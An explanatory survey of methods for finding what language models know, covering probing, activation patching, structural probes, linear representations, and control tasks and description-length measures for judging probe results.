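# Global explanations of what a language model knows: probing, concept analysis and knowledge localisation

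## Global explanations and the parts of a language model they examine

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It learns facts from the large body of text it is trained on, so it will usually continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers write such a fact as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A global explanation describes what a model has learned in general, which may include facts, grammar, the meanings of words or more abstract concepts. Researchers build it mostly by examining the numbers that the model computes while producing its output. Even for a single triple, they must first decide what would count as evidence that the model knows it.

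The obvious way to test what a language model knows is to ask it. According to *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Petroni and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills the blank in a sentence like "The capital of Germany is __", and many later researchers adopted the test. But rewording the sentence often changes the model's answer. It is also unclear what else a model must know to count as knowing a fact, such as whether it can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami without knowing that he lives in Miami. A correct answer is therefore only partial evidence of knowledge, and most work on global explanation looks inside the model for stronger evidence.

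### Local and global explanations

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, sort methods by what they explain. A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one input. For the France prompt, it might be a score for each word's contribution to the answer "Paris". A global explanation describes what the model's neurons, layers and larger modules have encoded, whatever the prompt. Zhao and colleagues list three main global approaches: probing, the analysis of single neurons, and methods based on human concepts. They also include mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour.

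A local explanation could show that "France" was the most important word in the prompt. It would not show whether the model also answers correctly when the prompt is reworded or names another country, or which parts of the model turn "France" into "Paris".

The line between global and local explanations is less clear than their definitions suggest. One well-known line of research treats certain blocks of the network as a memory for textual patterns. Zhao and colleagues classify this research as global explanation, while Luo and Specia (2024), in *From Understanding to Utilization*, classify it as local analysis, as part of the study of individual layers. It seems more useful to classify the claim than the tool. An experiment on one prompt about France supports a local explanation, and it begins to support a global one when the same result appears across many countries and wordings.

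A more recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, arranges methods by the strength of the evidence they give. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, and probing establishes what information its internal states contain. To show how the computation produces the behaviour, a researcher must intervene by changing something inside the model and observing the output.

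### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on a text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model first replaces every token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version of GPT-2 and many more in large models. Write $h_\ell^t$ for the vector at token $t$ after layer $\ell$. This is a hidden state, and researchers also call it an activation or a representation. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer updates it by addition:

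$$h_\ell^t = h_{\ell-1}^t + a_\ell^t + m_\ell^t$$

Here $a_\ell^t$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m_\ell^t$ the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Applying the equation layer by layer gives

$$h_\ell^t = h_0^t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( a_k^t + m_k^t \right)$$

so a hidden state is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because blocks add to it and never wipe it clean, information that layer 3 writes can still be present at layer 20 even if nothing in between has made use of it.

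Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. An attention block contains several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and each one before it, multiplies their vectors by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. In the France prompt, the last token is "is", and its starting vector contains nothing about France, so the information that leads the model to "Paris" has to reach that position through attention.

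The MLP block works on each token separately, with two weight matrices:

$$m_\ell^t = W_2\,\sigma\!\left(W_1 \tilde h_\ell^t + b_1\right) + b_2, \qquad \tilde h_\ell^t = h_{\ell-1}^t + a_\ell^t$$

The first matrix, $W_1$, expands the vector into a much longer one, the function $\sigma$ transforms each entry, and $W_2$ brings the result back to length $d$. In the original design, $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero. The constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned too. Each entry of the long middle vector is a neuron. A row of $W_1$ determines which hidden states make the neuron active, and the matching column of $W_2$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Some researchers therefore compare the block to a memory, with the rows as keys and the columns as values. Luo and Specia count $8d^2$ weights in a layer's MLP block and $4d^2$ in its attention block. Because the MLP block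 has two-thirds of the layer's weights, it is a natural first place to look for stored facts.

Newer models modify these parts. Llama 3 uses a gated MLP, which has a third matrix, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. The update is still additive, but in a mixture-of-experts model "the MLP block of layer 12" may refer to many MLPs, most of them unused for any given token.

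After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final token by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest logit, it is the model's most likely answer.

### Four meanings of "the model knows it"

Someone who says a model knows that Paris is the capital of France may mean that the model answers correctly, that the fact can be decoded from its hidden states, that its computation uses the fact, or that identifiable parameters store it. Researchers have often moved from one of these claims to another without saying so, although each can be true while the next is false.

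A crude model that gave "Paris" as the capital of every European country would be right about France. The word "Paris" would have to be recoverable from its last hidden state, since the logits are computed from that state, but its hidden states need not contain anything that separates true statements about capitals from false ones. Real models use milder versions of this shortcut. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 items from CounterFact, a popular test set, that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because it answered them correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on surface cues, such as a Swedish-sounding name suggesting a birthplace in Sweden. In a separate count, they identified 365 items on subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them.

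A model's answers can also make it seem to know less than it does. "The capital of France is" can be correctly continued with "a" as well as "Paris", so scoring only the expected word would count some known facts as unknown. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) reported a manual check of 100 factual prompts, in which 82 had more than one correct continuation among the model's top five.

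Decodability is the territory of probing. A probe is a small model that a researcher trains on the hidden states of a frozen language model to predict some property, and the usual choice is a linear classifier. It computes a score

$$s = w \cdot h_\ell^t + b$$

from a hidden state, with a learned vector $w$ and a learned constant $b$, and assigns the example to one class if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the classifier sorts examples by how far they lie along it. Given hidden states from many sentences about capitals, some true ("Paris is the capital of France") and some false ("Lyon is the capital of France"), a probe might learn a direction that separates them.

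Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. If a classifier that separates true sentences from false ones has an AUROC of 0.9, it scores the true sentence higher in nine out of ten random true-false pairs. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cut-off the researcher chooses between the classes.

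Probes are restricted to linear classifiers because a more powerful probe could work out the information itself, and its success would then be weak evidence about the network. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a format that later stages could easily use. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, since the rest of the brain can work it out, but no simple linear readout would find it. Success with a linear probe is better evidence that the network carries the information in an easily usable format.

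A model may not use the information that a probe decodes. While a model processes "France won the match", a probe might well decode "Paris" from the hidden state at "France", though nothing in the rest of the sentence depends on the capital. Even when the prompt asks for the capital, the probe may have picked up a copy of the information that later layers never read. Barez and colleagues mention such leftovers from earlier processing as a standard reason not to infer use from decodability. Some definitions of representation therefore require use. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a hidden state represents a property only if it correlates with the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. Information can also be decodable when the model answers incorrectly. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports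 models whose internal states rank the right answer above wrong ones more reliably than anything measurable from their outputs.

To find out whether a computation uses some information, a researcher has to interfere with it. The basic tool is activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a step-by-step procedure. Adapted to capitals, it goes like this. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save its activations. Then run it on "The capital of France is", but overwrite one activation, say the hidden state at the country token after layer 10, with the saved one from the Italy run. Let the later layers compute as usual and see how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome". Repeat for other layers, tokens and components. With $M$ as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", a common measure of the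 effect is

$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{France}}}{M_{\text{Italy}} - M_{\text{France}}}$$

If $M$ were −6 on the France prompt, 6 on the Italy prompt and 3 in the patched run (invented numbers), the result would be 0.75, meaning that patching this one activation reproduced three-quarters of the difference between the two runs. The choice of prompts limits what the experiment can detect. Both of these prompts ask for a capital, so patching between them finds components that process the country but misses any that process "capital" the same way in both.

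If patching a component leaves the output unchanged, the model may still have been using that component. Heimersheim and Nanda show that if either of two components is enough to produce "Paris", overwriting one of them changes nothing, although the model was using both. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, can therefore be wrong when it treats an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was somewhere else. Patching one place at a time can also miss cases where one component's effect depends on another's state, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) prove for simplified networks in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*

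Concept analysis can test both whether a concept is decodable from a model's hidden states and whether the model uses it. A concept vector is a direction in the space of hidden states that a researcher takes to represent a human concept, such as "capital city". Finding the direction shows that the concept is decodable, but showing that the model's output depends on that direction requires an intervention, such as adding the vector to the hidden states or removing it.

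The remaining claim is that particular parameters hold the fact. Parameters are the weights fixed by training, whereas hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about the other. Suppose a prompt states "Paris is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital. The model can copy the answer from the prompt. Patching would confirm that the model's computation uses the fact, even if the weights contained nothing about French geography.

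Patching a hidden state does not identify the weights behind it, because the state at layer 10, for example, sums the contributions of every layer before it. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined prompts of the form "The capital of France is". Nine MLP blocks, in layers 0, 1, 6 and 9 to 14, built up the vector at the country token, and seven attention heads between layers 14 and 21 then read from that token and raised the logit of the capital. It is hard to say which of these parts "contains" Paris. The location is a little clearer in GPT-2 small, where *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) found one attention head in layer 9 whose weights, applied to the vector for a country, yield the correct capital among the top five words. In that model, part of the mapping from countries to capitals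 is therefore located in an attention head, outside the MLP blocks.

Knowledge localisation is the search for where a language model stores particular facts. Its best-known method, causal tracing, is a variant of activation patching, so it gives direct evidence of which activations the model uses to produce an answer. Where the weights store the fact must be inferred from that evidence. Barez and colleagues warn that large transformers can hold the same information in many places at once, and that a component with a strong effect on the answer may be only a small part of the mechanism.

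## Training a classifier on hidden states

Probing starts with a property that a researcher can label, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The researcher collects sentences, marks each noun 1 for plural or 0 for singular, runs the sentences through the language model and saves the hidden state at every noun after every layer. This produces one set of labelled vectors per layer. The model is frozen (its weights don't change), so it cannot adapt to the task. The researcher then fits a probe to most of the vectors in each set and checks how well it predicts the labels of the rest.

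If "cats" appears in both the training and the test examples, a probe can get it right by memorising the word, so a stricter test uses nouns that were absent from training. The choice of token also affects the result. For a property of a whole sentence, researchers usually take the state at the last token, often a full stop, because in a GPT-style model only that token can draw on every word. The best test score from thirty layers is partly luck, so researchers usually choose the layer and other settings on a third set of examples, the development set, before running the test.

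### Logistic and mass-mean probes

The most common linear probe is logistic regression. It turns the score $s = w \cdot h + b$ into a probability that the label is 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The first part is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second part penalises a long $w$. Without it, if some plane separates the training examples perfectly, lengthening $w$ always lowers the loss and training never settles. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used this formula, tried eight values of $\alpha$ at each layer, and picked the value and the layer on a development set.

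A mass-mean probe needs no such search. The researcher averages the hidden states of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

A new state $h$ gets the score $\theta \cdot h$, and the cut-off is the score of the point midway between the two averages.

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, and two plural nouns had the states (2,1) and (3,2) while two singular nouns had (0,1) and (1,0). The plural average is (2.5, 1.5) and the singular average is (0.5, 0.5), so their difference is $\theta$ = (2,1). The midpoint between the averages is (1.5, 1), and its score, 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4, is the threshold. A new noun with the state (2,2) has a score of 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. Since 6 is above 4, the probe classifies the noun as plural.

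Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, first subtract the overall average from every state, which moves the cut-off to zero. In the example, the new noun becomes (0.5, 1) and scores 2.

Other directions also separate these four nouns. Along (1,1), for example, the plurals score 3 and 5 and the singulars both score 1. Logistic regression looks for the direction with the lowest loss, which usually makes it more accurate, but it can also fit accidental patterns in the training data. The mass-mean direction depends only on the two averages.

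### Edge probing and the order of BERT's layers

Much of the early probing work concerned BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learned by filling in hidden words, and each of its tokens receives information from the words on both sides. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) put eight standard language-analysis tasks into one format, called edge probing. Each example consists of one or two spans of text and a label. For "Mary pushed John", the spans might be "pushed" and "Mary", and the label would be Mary's role as the one pushing. The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans, pools each span into one vector, and passes the result through a small two-layer network. Any information the probe uses from the rest of the sentence must therefore already be in the spans' vectors.

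To measure what context added, they trained the same probe on the model's starting vectors, which contain no information about the surrounding words. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe predicts.

| Task | What the probe predicts | Starting vectors | BERT-large, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
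| Part of speech | Noun, verb, adjective and so on | 88.1 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | The type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | The grammatical link between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 |
| Semantic roles | Who did what to whom | 76.5 | 92.3 |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Proto-roles | Properties such as whether the participant is aware | 81.6 | 84.1 |

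Tenney and colleagues concluded that context helps mainly with syntax and much less with meaning. Proto-role labelling, a semantic task, fits that conclusion, but in BERT-large context helped coreference, also a semantic task, as much as it helped syntactic dependencies. Much of the gain came from nearby words. In ELMo, an older network they also tested, a baseline limited to two words on either side closed 79% of the gap between the starting vectors and the full model.

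A second paper that year made a bolder claim. Older language software often worked as a pipeline, with separate programs that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then found names, semantic roles and coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. They trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ that layer $\ell$ brought. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by improvement:

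$$\bar{E} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

The "expected layer" is an average of the layers, weighted by how much F1 rises at each. If F1 rose by 10 points at layer 1, by 4 at layer 2 and by 2 at layer 10 (invented numbers), the expected layer would be (10 + 8 + 20)/16, or about 2.4. Part-of-speech tagging had the lowest expected layer, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto a place, and the label changed to an organisation only after the probes had identified Toronto as the object of "smoked".

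The averages behind this widely accepted claim depend on the length of the test examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the result and sorted the test examples by how many words they spanned. At every length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities, but the order reversed when the dependency examples were long and the entity examples were short. They could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths.

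Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, raised a different problem. The expected layers correlated strongly with the pipeline order (r = 0.93), but every task had its largest improvement within the first four of 24 layers, and six of the eight had it in the first. The later tasks in the pipeline mostly had improvements spread more evenly over the layers, which is enough to raise their expected layer. A second measure, based on the weight a probe learned to give each layer, correlated only weakly with the pipeline order (r = 0.32). Niu and colleagues called the claim "at best, inconclusive", which seems right. Some tasks need more layers than others before a probe succeeds, but this is poor evidence that BERT carries out the steps of a pipeline one after another.

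### Reading a syntax tree from distances

An edge probe labels spans that the researcher has already chosen. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tests whether hidden states contain the whole syntax tree of a sentence. In a dependency tree, a link joins each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was", while "store", the word just before "was", is four links away.

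The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that maps hidden states into a new space, where the squared distance between two words should equal their distance in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^{\!\top}\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Training adjusts $B$ to minimise the gap between the two distances over all pairs of words in a set of hand-parsed sentences. The square has a geometric justification. If every link in the tree has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras' theorem squared distances add up along any path just as links do. Ordinary distances cannot do this for a tree that branches, because a word with three neighbours would have to lie exactly halfway between each pair of them, which is impossible unless two of them coincide.

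To recover the tree, the researcher computes the distances between all pairs of words in a new sentence and builds a minimum spanning tree by linking the closest pair first, then the next closest, skipping any link that would close a loop, until every word is connected. The links have no direction, so a second probe estimates each word's depth from the squared length of $Bh$, and the researcher treats the deeper of two linked words as the dependent. According to Oliver's Notes, a personal website, the original probe recovered 79.8% of the correct links from layer 7 of BERT-base and 82.5% from layer 15 of BERT-large. Hewitt and Manning found no comparable trees in simpler baselines. Hewitt's blog post on the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, limits the conclusion to the claim that a probe of this form can extract syntax, which is narrower than the claim that the model has learned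 it.

### Holmes and the comparison of many models

For years, most probing results came from a few models. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 274 probing studies and found that researchers had tested 72% of the tasks on BERT but few on recent large models. Its benchmark applies the same linear probes to 59 models, using 208 data sets on word forms, syntax, meaning, reasoning and discourse. The probes did better on word forms and syntax than on meaning, reasoning and discourse, and scores generally rose with model size.

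Most surprisingly, among models with at most 220 million parameters, BERT-style encoders won 52% of their comparisons with other models, while GPT-style decoders won 21%. On common words such as "the", even a decoder with 70 billion parameters gave less stable part-of-speech results than BERT. Waldis and colleagues suggest that decoders do worse because a token's vector contains no information about the words after it. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because Holmes uses only the last layer, which in a decoder is closest to predicting the next token. Wang and colleagues found that middle layers generally worked best for judging grammar. The ranking is therefore more reliable as a comparison of the models' last layers than as a comparison of everything they encode.

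A full run takes a lot of computation, so Waldis and colleagues also made FlashHolmes, which needs about 3% as much. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) uses it to compare small, large and compressed models.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes have succeeded on so many properties that many researchers suspect a general rule. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that language models represent many high-level concepts as directions, so that a hidden state is roughly a sum

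$$h \approx \sum_i c_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $c_i$ is how strongly the concept is present. If that is true, a dot product with a suitable vector can recover $c_i$. A stronger version adds that moving the state along $v_i$ changes how the model treats the concept, which only an intervention can test.

Evidence for the hypothesis has to come from new examples, because a linear probe can separate its training examples whether or not the hypothesis is true. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a plane can divide almost any set of $d+1$ points into any two groups, so with 4,096-dimensional states the probe can perfectly fit random labels on 4,000 examples. New examples provide stronger evidence the less they resemble the training data.

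The best-known evidence comes from probes that predict quantities rather than classes. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran place names through Llama 2 models, took the hidden state at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude from it. They also predicted dates, such as the year a historical figure died or a news headline appeared. The linear probes predicted both locations and dates well on examples held out from training. Larger models gave better results, and nonlinear probes performed only slightly better than linear ones.

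The probe's success supports the idea that place and date lie along directions in the hidden states, but a probe could also do well by learning which country a name belongs to and where that country is. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld all the places in a country or state from training at once. The errors grew, though the predictions stayed better than chance. So the hidden states do contain geographical information, but part of the probe's apparent precision came from training on neighbouring places.

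### Probes for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 apply linear probes for grammaticality to newer models and test the probes on constructions unlike their training data. A language model assigns every sentence a probability, but that probability depends on many things besides grammar, so a common mistake can be more probable than a correct sentence about something unusual. The studies test whether hidden states separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in a way that probability does not.

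Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained logistic probes on the hidden states of six Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, to tell the originals from the damaged versions. They then tested the probes on quite different errors, using BLiMP's 67,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". The probes scored the correct sentence higher in 80 to 88% of pairs, compared with 75 to 80% for the models' own length-adjusted probabilities.

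The probes' advantage over probability was larger on CoLA, where sentences come one at a time, so a method cannot compare near-identical pairs. Their AUROC was about 0.75 to 0.82, against 0.63 to 0.69 for probability. On a third test, SyntaxGym, the probes reached only about 0.58 to 0.69, but probability was close to guessing. However, probability was more accurate in all six models on pairs that tested ellipsis, the omission of words that the reader can supply. It was also better at distinguishing plausible sentences from implausible ones (an actor winning an award versus winning a battle), as expected if the probes respond mainly to grammar.

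Li and Kim used mass-mean probes on the last layer of 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the probes to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested them on the 67 parts of BLiMP, each of which covers one construction. They counted a probe as successful on a part if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels, and by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13% in the smallest model to 94% in Qwen3-14B.

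In a second experiment, Li and Kim fitted each probe to a single construction, such as subject–verb agreement, and tested it on the others. Leaving out all tests on related constructions lowered the success rate at the final token by only about two points on average. The probes failed at the word just before an error, as they should, since the sentence contains no error at that point. To rule out probability as the explanation, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.

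The bar for "success" is low, however, as the five models with the strongest results averaged about 67% accuracy on English, where guessing gives 50%. The direction generalises widely but gets many individual sentences wrong. Wang and colleagues got higher figures partly because they used a more flexible probe and a better layer, and partly because they compared sentences in pairs, which is easier than judging them one at a time.

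Both teams also tried English-trained probes on other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, Wang and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.83 on Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, compared with 0.47 to 0.66 for probability. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. Li and Kim's success rates barely fell across languages in the Llama models but dropped sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so only some models share a direction between languages.

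Nobody labelled the training text of these models for grammar, so it is not obvious why such a direction should exist. Li and Kim point to an explanation that other researchers have proposed for truth: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model predicts text better if it tracks whether the text is true. It is unknown whether ungrammatical sentences cluster in the same way, but researchers could check because the training data of the Pythia and OLMo models is public.

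## Controls that show what a probe's accuracy means

A probe may give 97% of the words in new sentences the right part-of-speech tag because the model has worked out parts of speech, or because the probe learned the task itself from thousands of labelled words. In the second case, the probe could recognise each word from its hidden state and look up the word's usual tag, so the model would contribute only the word's identity. An untrained network with random weights might then do almost as well, since its hidden states also differ from word to word. To choose between these explanations, researchers compare the probe's score with the score it would get if one of them were true.

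### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe could be by memorising words. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. Then they trained the same type of probe to predict the random tags, which they called a control task. A language model cannot have encoded tags that researchers made up afterwards, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. The probe has to guess the tags of words that were absent from its own training data.

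Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe scores 95% on the real task and 60% on the control, its selectivity is 35 points. A larger probe that scores 97% and 90% has a selectivity of 7 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is weaker evidence about the hidden states because it memorises so well.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, the older network that Tenney and colleagues had also probed. They used the probes to tag parts of speech and to find the word that a given word depends on. The control version of the second task randomly assigned each word to always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

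| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer, far fewer neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Grammatical links | Bilinear (the equivalent of linear for pairs of words) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammatical links | One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

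In part-of-speech tagging, a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons added 0.1 points of real accuracy and more than 21 points of memorisation. The larger probe also often tagged names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself was combining signs of plurality with signs of a name, a combination the model may never have made. For grammatical links, the larger probe was clearly more accurate, but its low selectivity does not show whether the extra accuracy came from the model or the probe.

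Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6% from its second. It reached 96.3% from an untrained network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, so judging by accuracy alone, the second layer seemed to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech. But selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Word identity was harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe's accuracy there must have depended more on other information.

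A control task is only useful if its labels follow the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In tagging, the obvious shortcut to suspect is word identity, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses random tags for each word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

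Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise selectivity in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They argue that memorising words is part of knowing a language and that a probe should not be penalised for it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had ranked it the most selective. The hidden states also contribute to a control score, because the probe has to recover the word's identity from them. Low selectivity is best taken as a warning that the probe could have memorised its answers, not as evidence that it did.

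### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Hewitt and Liang had to try many probe sizes to find selective ones. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that makes this search unnecessary because it includes the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The clearer the relation between hidden states and labels, the shorter her message can be.

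In the version they call online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob has no probe at first, so each label in the first block costs $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. Both then train identical probes on that block. If the probe gives a label the probability $p$, an ideal code can send that label in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions make the second block cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far, send the next block, and continue to the end. The total length is

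$$L = n_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=2}^{m} \sum_{j \in B_i} \log_2 q_{i-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $m$ is the number of blocks, and $B_i$ is the set of examples in block $i$. The term $q_{i-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all the blocks before block $i$ gives to the correct label $y_j$ when it receives the hidden state $h_j$.

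Suppose there are 100 labels of two kinds, split into blocks of 10, 40 and 50. Encoding the first block takes 10 bits. If ten examples are enough for the probe to give each correct label a probability of 0.9, the next 40 labels take about 6 bits, and if the probability then rises to 0.95, the last 50 take about 4. The total is about 20 bits. A second probe that still gives each label a probability of 0.5 after ten examples takes 40 bits for the middle block and about 54 in total, even if it then matches the first probe on the last block and has the same final accuracy.

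The probe's accuracy on ELMo's starting vectors was misleading because it was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real part-of-speech tags (93.7%). The online code was shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. In the first layer above, the difference was larger, at 96,000 bits compared with 515,000. Voita and Titov repeated the test on the starting vectors with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

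They also tried a second code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes neurons that save fewer bits than they take to describe. The two codes gave consistent results. In layer 1, the second code reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags.

Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's starting vectors with random ones, part-of-speech accuracy in the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code length grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

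### Whether a hidden state can contain new information

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection, which concerns the whole idea of asking how much information a hidden state contains. In information theory, the information that hidden states $R$ give about a property $T$, such as a part of speech, is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property $T$ in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden states $R$ are known. The model computes $R$ from the sentence $S$, and no computation can add information about $T$ that its input lacks (the data-processing inequality), so $I(T;R)$ is at most $I(T;S)$. If different sentences always produce different hidden states, the hidden states determine the sentence, and the two quantities are equal.

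BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text does, whatever BERT has learned. The same holds for an untrained network, as long as it gives different sentences different hidden states. It also follows that researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, because any probe gives only a lower limit on $I(T;R)$, and a better probe gives a limit closer to the true value. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the information in the hidden states.

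The usual reply is that researchers care how easily a probe can extract the information, as in the earlier example of the retina. Pimentel and colleagues accept this interpretation and ask for a rigorous definition of ease. Description length is one candidate, but it measures how easily a chosen type of probe can extract the information, which may differ from how easily the model's own layers can.

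Their experiments used large probes to compare multilingual BERT with fastText, whose word vectors stay the same in every sentence, in eleven languages. BERT gave more information about parts of speech in only five of them, and the largest gain was 8.8% of the total uncertainty. In Turkish, BERT was 4.2% behind. In theory that cannot happen, because BERT's hidden states identify the word and so must contain at least as much information as the word alone. With limited training data, the probe had failed to extract all of that information. For grammatical links, BERT did better in all eleven languages, by up to 12%. Tagging parts of speech is evidently a weak test of what a model does with context, since most words nearly always have the same tag.

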